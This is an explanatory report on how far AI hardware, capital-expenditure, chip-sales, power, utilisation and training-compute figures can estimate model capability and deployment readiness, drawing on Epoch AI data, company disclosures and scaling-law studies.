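# Whether hardware and investment figures reliably estimate what AI systems can do and whether they are ready to deploy

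## What do hardware and investment figures count, and what are they taken to show?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Companies report much of what they spend, and outsiders can estimate a good part of the rest. Regulators, investors, intelligence analysts and forecasters therefore use hardware and investment figures to judge how capable AI systems are and how soon people will be able to use them, which are harder to observe. How well this works depends first on what the figures count.

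At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had data centres able to draw about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that this gave OpenAI the computing power of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI included the gigawatt figure in an April 2026 memo to investors, alongside its own estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for its rival Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its early build-out gave it a key advantage, just after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model called Mythos.

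OpenAI drew more than one conclusion from the gap. It said compute, or computing power, was "now a product constraint", as quoted in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, so the company with more of it could serve more customers. Quartz (2026) describes a further argument that stronger models and better hardware lower costs, so investment in infrastructure reinforces itself. OpenAI also cited an analyst who suspected that a shortage of compute had helped persuade Anthropic to release Mythos only to selected partners. OpenAI thus used a figure for electricity to support claims about customer service, model quality and a competitor's motives. The figure is closely related to the claim about service but only distantly to the other two. On the question of motive, Anthropic itself had pointed to the model's cybersecurity risk.

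Policy analysts reason in the same way about countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power in 2026 than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, and infers that this would help Chinese developers close the gap with the leading American models. Investors may treat similar figures as a warning. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting quarterly results in the autumn of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes much of the fall to doubts about the returns on their AI spending.

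### What each figure counts

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of it for those four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. This total covers more than AI hardware, because some of the money pays for leases on future data centres, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). It also excludes the rent that developers pay for chips, which is an operating expense. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts Anthropic's compute in that category. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To the extent that this was rent, the chips are recorded in the accounts of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google,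 so adding the two sums would count the same hardware twice.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips have been sold mainly from the revenue of Nvidia and the other suppliers. Chips differ in strength, so Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The choice of unit can make a large difference to measured growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the supplier Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's chips by about 65% by number of chips but by about 100% in H100-equivalents.

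Computing power is the better measure, but it is calculated from chips' rated specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. When its researchers also accounted for memory and communication between chips, they found that the capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Sales figures may also include chips that have not yet been installed. Suppliers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, sometimes a firm that assembles servers, and Epoch AI warns that installation can take further weeks or months.

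Figures for chips owned are easily confused with figures for chips used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so a table of owners almost leaves out two of the leading developers. Google owns an enormous fleet but divides it between Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers in proportions it does not publish, so Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimates for the five developers it covers add up to about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. Suppliers had delivered more than 15 million by then, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so most of the world's AI chips were probably doing something other than building and running the best-known models.

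Power capacity is the electricity that a site, or a company's sites together, can draw. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips do, so estimates for the same building can differ by a factor of two depending on which is counted. The amount of computing per watt also varies. OpenAI's capacity grew about 9-fold in watts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but about 17-fold in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in China with 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against about 1.1 for OpenAI, so comparing the two in watts alone would overrate the Chinese site by about a factor of two.

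Epoch also puts the cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion now and $13.3 billion after an expansion it projects for 2028. Both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is Epoch's general figure for building a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Epoch therefore probably calculated the cost from the power figure, in which case the two are not independent evidence.

Training compute belongs to a single model. It is the total number of FLOP that a developer used to produce it, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers:

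training compute = combined peak speed of the chips × running time × share of that peak doing useful work

If a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second runs for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and does useful work at 40% of that peak, it performs about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The training compute of the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes mainly to larger machines. But a training run uses only part of a developer's hardware. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. Epoch estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute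 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Some of these figures measure stocks, such as the chips a company has on a given date, and others measure flows, such as capital expenditure or the chips sold in a quarter. A stock and its flow can grow at different rates. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital expenditure over their lifetimes at more than $2 trillion, including over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their quarterly spending had risen 84% in a year, while their total spending to date grew by about a third in those nine months. Older additions make up much less of the total for chips, because the last two years of shipments account for a large majority of all the AI computing power that suppliers have delivered.

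### From money to result

Between a budget and anything useful lie several steps:

1. Money, which a company or a state commits.
2. Chips, which suppliers make and deliver.
3. Working computation: chips in place, with power, doing useful work.
4. A trained model.
5. A deployed system, meaning the model with its tools, its safeguards and its price.
6. An organisation whose people can use the system.
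7. A result, such as higher output or a military advantage.

Something can go wrong at each step from investment to deployment. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Chips can sit idle. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get different models, and an army can buy a system that its soldiers have not learned to use in combat.

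Using a figure from the top of the list to estimate something at the bottom means estimating every step in between, and the errors multiply. If three steps are each predictable to within a factor of two, and all three errors run the same way, the final estimate can be off by up to a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, a factor of about 3.3 is more typical. For example, Epoch estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of the most advanced models at the same time as agents. That is a fivefold range, and it doesn't cover how good the agents' work would be.

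Ability also needs to be divided into three parts. Measured capability is a model's score on standard tests. Effective capability is what a system achieves in the setting where people use it, with that setting's tools, users and limits. Deployment readiness means that a system is reliable, safe and affordable enough to use, and that its users are prepared.

A high score does not guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of test scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found the work of an earlier model, Fable 5, at least as good as a professional's on only 15.8% of paid freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the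 test first came out. Even a model that can do useful work may not be ready to deploy. Anthropic considered Mythos its most powerful model, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that the company at first limited it to selected partners for safety reasons.

### Test scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The standard tests, or benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark tells models apart only over a limited range, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones all near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks in one number per model, with a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out and that comes from the scoring of school examinations. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty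 D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For example, Epoch AI rates ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at a difficulty of 145.4, and expects a model at 140 to score 25% on it and a model at 150 to score 72%. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch uses no compute data in the calculation, so if the index rises with training compute, that is not a result of how the index is calculated. The index does inherit the faults of the tests. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do so more aggressively. A single number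 also hides uneven skills, which *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to address by scoring four abilities separately.

### Why people use indirect figures at all

The alternative to using these figures is to test the models, but outsiders can usually do that only after the developer releases them, good tests are expensive, and developers can choose which results to publish. Hardware is visible much earlier. Large technology companies tell investors in January roughly what they will spend by December, and Epoch tracks the growth of the Horinger site partly through satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. Companies are also easier to compare in dollars and watts, which are roughly the same everywhere, than on the different benchmarks they prefer.

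Hardware and investment figures are also hard to fake. A large data centre leaves traces in its suppliers' accounts and on the ground, so others can check a company's claims. OpenAI had good reason to make Anthropic look small in its memo, but the memo's figures put Anthropic at 74% of OpenAI's capacity, above the 68% given by Epoch's central estimates in H100-equivalents.

Outsiders can often see how much hardware a company has without knowing how much of it went into a particular model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of which hardware was used for at least 40% of top models. Epoch could estimate training compute for only 44 of the 70 notable new models of 2023.

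### What "reliable" can mean

A hardware figure used as an indirect measure of ability may get the level right, or only the ranking, or only the direction of change. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, for example, gives the wrong weight but still ranks the members of a family correctly and shows whether one of them has gained or lost weight. A hardware figure that does none of these well may still help identify the few cases that deserve a closer look.

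Levels are the hardest to get right, and the hardware figures are uncertain even before anyone infers anything from them. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Rankings can be more certain than levels. If two companies both buy from Nvidia and the main uncertainty is Nvidia's total chip sales, a higher total raises both estimates, so their order may hold even where the intervals overlap. But this ranks the companies only by chip holdings. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and told investors that its lead was widening, yet in November 2026 the commentator Parekh (2026) gave both the same model score in *AI*.

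The direction of change is even easier to establish. Fitzgerald's $210 billion and the $207 billion in Business Standard are slightly different counts, but both show spending up by more than 80% in a year. The rise in spending does not show how fast models improved.

Flagging models for closer review is the least demanding use of these figures. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The threshold has to flag most of the models that matter without flagging too many to examine, but it doesn't have to measure how capable each one is. Keeping the number of flagged models manageable gets harder every year. In 2025 Epoch projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, would grow from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

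## How much of the money and hardware becomes working computation?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, up from the little over $640 billion they planned in January. Fitzgerald attributes about $220 billion of the current total to Amazon, $195–205 billion to Google, $170 billion to Microsoft and $135–145 billion to Meta. Some of this money never becomes working computation, and some becomes it only after months of delay.

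### What the spending buys

Buildings, land and power equipment take a large share of the money. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centres the other 35%. Its total capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, so at most about $33 billion went on computing equipment. Microsoft (2026) reported a similar split for April to June, when roughly two-thirds of its $41 billion in capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly ordinary processors and graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). The share rose to three-quarters of $45.2 billion in the next quarter, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

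These shares imply that Microsoft's quarterly spending on short-lived assets rose 24%, from about $27 billion to $34 billion. The amount of new hardware probably rose by less, because memory and storage had become more expensive. If prices had risen 10%, for example, Microsoft would have bought only about 13% more equipment.

Over longer periods, AI chips have delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The large cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by about 70% in 2025. At the usual price trend, that would buy 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new computing power as in 2024, but Epoch estimates that the actual increase worldwide was 2.7 times. A forecast based on spending and the price trend would therefore have been about a fifth too low.

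In 2026, by contrast, developers who rented chips got less computation for their money, so their spending could grow much faster than their compute. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of the year and May. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and it probably ended that year with over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch suspects that the price of the xAI deal includes a large premium.

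Accounting rules also change the totals. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capital expenditure on the day the lease begins, but leaves out operating leases. In July it extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which turned many future leases into operating leases. CFO Dive reports that this cut the company's capital expenditure forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. The later cut to $170 billion came from late deliveries by other firms. The accounting change therefore made up about three-quarters of the $20 billion reduction, and it did not affect how much hardware Microsoft would have.

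The four-company total omits some other spending entirely. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### From sold to running

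Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This estimate is later and higher than the "more than 15 million" in its data explorer. Epoch does not know how many of these chips were running. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents, would have been running at the end of 2025. If they take six months, the figure would have been about 12 million. Both figures are scenarios based on an assumed delay, not a count of working chips.

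A delay of a few months matters this much because the stock is growing so quickly. If the stock multiplies by g each year and chips take d years to start running, the share in operation is:

share running = g^(−d)

Epoch estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025. With g = 3, a three-month delay leaves 76% of the chips running and a six-month delay leaves 58%, close to Epoch's two scenarios. At 20% annual growth, a three-month delay would leave 96% running. Sales figures therefore overstate working capacity more when the stock is growing faster.

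The evidence on delays is patchy. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Microsoft says that in its largest regions it nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and first use over the year to June 2026, then cut it by about another 20% in the following quarter for its newest Nvidia chips. But these times start when the hardware reaches the operator, which may be some time after the supplier has booked the sale. Some hardware also now waits in a warehouse before it reaches a data centre.

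Amazon is the best-documented case of hardware being delivered before it can be used. Business Insider reported on 21 October 2026 that Amazon's cloud division was taking early delivery of Nvidia server racks, with $5 billion worth expected in August and about $3 billion a month after that. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) explains that Amazon stored some of them in warehouses because its data centres lacked the electricity to run them. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that some sites had floor space for more racks but no power, and that one team had no clear way to move its incoming racks to a data centre.

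These accounts all rely on the same internal emails, and they do not establish how many racks were idle. If deliveries followed the plan, Amazon received about $8 billion worth of racks ahead of schedule in August and September, roughly a tenth of its capital expenditure for the quarter. Those deliveries could have added at most that much to the warehouses over the two months. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports Amazon's reply that keeping finished hardware near its destination is "best business practice". Amazon also denied that it lacked an overall plan for deploying the racks. Its explanation is plausible, since a company that waited until every building was ready might lose its place in the queue for chips. The reply also confirms that Amazon pays for some hardware well before it can use it.

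Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs and draws up to 142 kilowatts, so a thousand of them can need almost as much electricity as the computing equipment in the Horinger data centre in China. Money can't always speed up the supply. An Amazon executive told his team that skilled plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that the company would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for the two or three years the projects take.

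Estimates for the whole industry are much less certain. In September, Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI build-out, estimated that $200–300 billion worth of chips were in storage or without power. The four largest spenders invested about $380 billion in the second and third quarters combined. If two-thirds of that went on servers, they spent about $255 billion on them, which is roughly the value of the hardware they would have waiting if every server took six months to start running. Zitron's figure is therefore possible, but it is at the pessimistic end of Epoch's range, and much of the hardware would still be going through normal installation. Morgan Stanley forecasts that American data centre developers will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need, but that forecast covers future projects and doesn't measure how many chips are idle now.

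The timing of deliveries can raise or lower capital expenditure. Early deliveries raised Amazon's spending before the racks were running, while late deliveries lowered Microsoft's spending in the third quarter. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, still grew by 48%, partly because engineers found ways to serve more customers with the existing machines. Even so, Microsoft's finance chief said that demand exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company can be short of working capacity while its new chips sit in a warehouse, because it lacks powered buildings to run them in.

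### Model FLOP utilisation

A running chip never does as much useful work as its specification allows. Engineers measure the difference with model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = useful FLOP per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip)

The useful FLOP are those the model's own mathematics requires. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, train a model with 70 billion parameters and process 900,000 tokens per second. The useful work is 6 × 70 billion × 900,000, or about 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The chips' combined peak is about 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 38%.

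All 1,000 chips in this example are running, but no operator gets close to 100% of peak. The other 62% is lost here largely because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some of their calculations are overhead.

The Information reports that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 11% over several weeks, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. MFU is the share of the chips' theoretical peak computation that goes into the model, so an MFU of 11% doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. A researcher at a rival company called 11% "appallingly low" but said that most competitors find it difficult to get past 40%, so 40% is a better standard for comparison than 100%.

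Epoch AI puts xAI's two Colossus sites at about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 11% MFU, they would do as much work as 60,500 H100-equivalents running at perfect efficiency (550,000 × 0.11). A good operator could do the same work with about 151,000 H100-equivalents at 40% MFU, or about 141,000 at 43%. By this calculation, xAI got about a quarter as much useful work out of its hardware as a good operator would have.

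The 11% figure comes from one unnamed source and covers only a few weeks. It is also an average over the whole fleet, so it doesn't distinguish slow chips from idle ones. If half of xAI's chips had been idle and the other half had run at 22%, the average would still have been 11%. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to gaps between training runs, when researchers study their results and decide what to do next, so some of xAI's chips were probably idle some of the time. But the unused capacity isn't permanently lost, because another operator can take over the chips, as Anthropic did when it leased Colossus 1, and may use them better.

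MFU also depends on the kind of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the first large pass over text on the H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 counts as a full H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but data moves to and from it more slowly. For training by trial and reward, they assume only 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. A model in this kind of training spends much of its time producing answers for scoring, which uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. As developers do more of this training, their average MFU may fall even if they run their machines as well as before.

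The formula also requires choosing which peak to use, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit ones. Useful work that comes to 40% of the first peak is only 26% of the second. Two companies' MFU figures are comparable only if both used the same peak, and published figures often omit it.

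TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports Cast AI's finding that average GPU utilisation is 5% across tens of thousands of clusters that businesses run on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, so it has an interest in a low figure. It measured how much of the GPU capacity that customers pay for is in use at a given moment, which is different from MFU, so the figure cannot be compared with xAI's 11%. The finding concerns ordinary businesses that reserve more chips than they need, often because they fear being unable to get them later, and it does not apply to the large AI developers. But it does suggest that a cloud company can have rented out all its chips while many of them do very little.

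Better software can raise output without any new hardware. Microsoft increased the amount of work its systems do for Copilot, its AI assistant, fourfold between January and July 2026, and by more than 50% again in the following quarter. It credits improvements to its models, chips and software, so not all of the increase comes from higher utilisation. Anyone who judged Copilot's capacity only by Microsoft's chip purchases would still have missed most of the increase.

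### What running chips do

Working chips may not be used for the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about the installation delay, since OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the total if 16 million were operating and 14% if 12 million were. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used an estimated 20–30%, and the total is probably still below half when the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included.

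The rest goes to many uses. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that use Google's own models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Smaller developers, freely downloadable language models, image generators, robotics and biology account for more. This work is useful but contributes little or nothing to the abilities of the leading models.

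AI developers divide their spending mainly between research and development (R&D) and inference. Epoch AI has collected spending figures for four developers, and Denain and Wu estimate how much of the R&D share went to final training runs, which produce the released models.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
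| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The figures for R&D and inference at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are the most reliable, because both companies disclosed them when they listed their shares in January 2026. OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost amortized over several years. Epoch assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the amount to $2 billion, then added $3 billion for training. Anthropic's figures come from press reports. Epoch estimated Anthropic's inference spending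 from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue all went to running models.

None of the final-run shares is a disclosed figure. The companies published their total spending or investors leaked it, but Epoch had to estimate what each final run cost. For most models, Denain and Wu convert training compute into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

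A final training run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would cost about $22 million at 25% MFU and $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allow for an MFU of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00, so the cost could range from $12 million to $56 million. MFU therefore affects both how much computation a company gets and how well outsiders can estimate what the company did with it.

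Epoch used a different method for GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI released in the period. It estimated that the final run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per chip per hour. Combining the lowest values gives about $130 million, and combining the highest gives about $1.2 billion. Even this unlikely maximum is less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion, so final runs probably took a small part of the company's R&D spending in 2024.

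MiniMax's share is less certain. A large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million (90% interval). At the top of that range, final runs would make up close to half of MiniMax's R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, the central estimate of the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. Denain and Wu also use a total of $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch's spending table gives $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. If the table is right, the twelve-month total must be higher and the share of final runs lower. Z.ai's 12.3% is also uncertain because its disclosed R&D compute covers rented services but not the hardware it owns.

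These are also shares of money, and shares of computation may differ. Experiments lose more time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on them usually yields fewer useful FLOP. If final runs took 10% of the money and ran at 40% MFU, while the other work ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the useful computation.

Developers use the remaining R&D compute to test ideas at small scale, produce artificial training data and train models that they never release. Some of this work makes the next final run more effective, but it doesn't appear in the training compute of any released model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs kept their 2024 share of R&D compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute. On the hardware that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, this is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of all those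 sold worldwide by then. On that estimate, OpenAI could have doubled the compute for its final runs without new chips by moving another 5% of its total compute from other work.

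## How well does training compute predict a model's test scores?

A final training run uses only a small part of a developer's hardware, but its compute is the hardware figure most closely connected to the finished model. Developers can use it to forecast very accurately how well a model will predict text. Test scores are harder to forecast, especially for outsiders comparing models from many developers.

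### From prediction error to test scores

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

A scaling law is a formula for how this error falls as the developer uses more compute. In a simple version that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, the relationship is a straight line in logarithms:

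log(error) = a + b × log(compute), with b below zero

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. If b were −0.05, for example, the cut would be 11% each time. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues separated the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

loss = F + A / N^α + B / D^β

In the scaling law, F is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Developers use such laws to plan large training runs from the results of small ones.

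Loss can fall smoothly without test scores rising smoothly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where the connection weakens. They measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests.

A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most probable wrong answer 2%. A larger model gives them 3% and 5%, and the largest gives them 6% and 5%. The probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the three models score zero, zero and one. The largest model would also have scored zero if it had given the wrong answer 7%.

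Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. These results are for single questions, and an average over a whole test is usually smoother.

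Scores on tasks with several steps can also jump suddenly when a model improves gradually. If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, increasing its success rate per step from 80% to 90% to 95% raises its score from 11% to 35% to 60%.

Irregular trends are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Ten of these tasks also appeared in another group's experiments, and at least three followed a different pattern there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores moved up and down in one set of experiments but rose smoothly in the other.

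The 39% covers only the step from loss to score, so it doesn't directly measure how well compute predicts scores. Some of the irregularity also comes from the range of models. The second group's results showed no trend on one test, BoolQ, because the group's models had at most a billion parameters and their losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make the trends more predictable.

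A developer who changes only the scale of training can already do much better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with the same method, the same mix of data and 20 tokens per parameter. They then related accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. Training compute for the most notable models has recently grown 4.1-fold a year, so a 6.7-fold increase takes about 16 months. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a programming test from models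 trained with up to 1,000 times less compute.

The Apple formula leaves out runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, so it can't forecast a skill that small models do not yet show. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints that make a test easier and measuring how the score changes with both compute and the amount of help. Its median error in forecasting the largest model's score was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard law that uses compute alone.

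Keeping the pretraining data constant probably helps predict scores too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the data stay the same, even when the model's design changes. This isn't always enough, since Lourie and colleagues found irregular trends even with constant data. A developer can keep the data constant across its own models, but models from different developers are nearly always trained on different data.

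### What compute explains across 809 models

Outsiders can't run a series of small experiments with OpenAI's or Google's methods, so they have to compare finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrects the scores for guessing. With ten options per question, guessing would give 10%, so a raw score of 55% becomes 50% after the correction.

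Their regression equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- **y** is the corrected score. The left side is its log-odds, which is zero at a score of 50% and changes ever more steeply as the score approaches 0% or 100%.
- **β₀** is a constant that sets the overall level.
- **c** is training compute, which they calculate as 6 × parameters × training tokens. **β_c** is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
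- **δ** is the advantage of a model's release period, to capture improvements that spread through the whole industry. There are three periods of roughly a year or less.
- **ν** is the advantage of a model's developer, compared with a group of small developers. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- **ε** is everything else that makes a model better or worse than its compute, period and developer would suggest.

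The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would rise to 69% (odds of 2.2 to 1). The same increase would take a model from 10% to 20%, or from 90% to 95%, so it adds fewer points near either end of the scale.

The coefficient is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.17. A model that scores 50% could therefore reach anywhere from 60% to 76% with ten times the compute. Among models from major developers, the coefficient was lower for the larger half, at 0.47, which would raise the score to only 61%, while the smaller half's coefficient of 1.10 would raise it to 75%. The overall coefficient may overstate how much extra compute improves the scores of the largest models.

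Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance. Larger models also tend to be newer and to come from richer companies, so the contributions of these factors overlap. To separate their contributions, Mertens and colleagues add the factors to the regression in every possible order and average how much each improves the fit. Compute, release period and developer together explain 53% of the differences, and the other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%.

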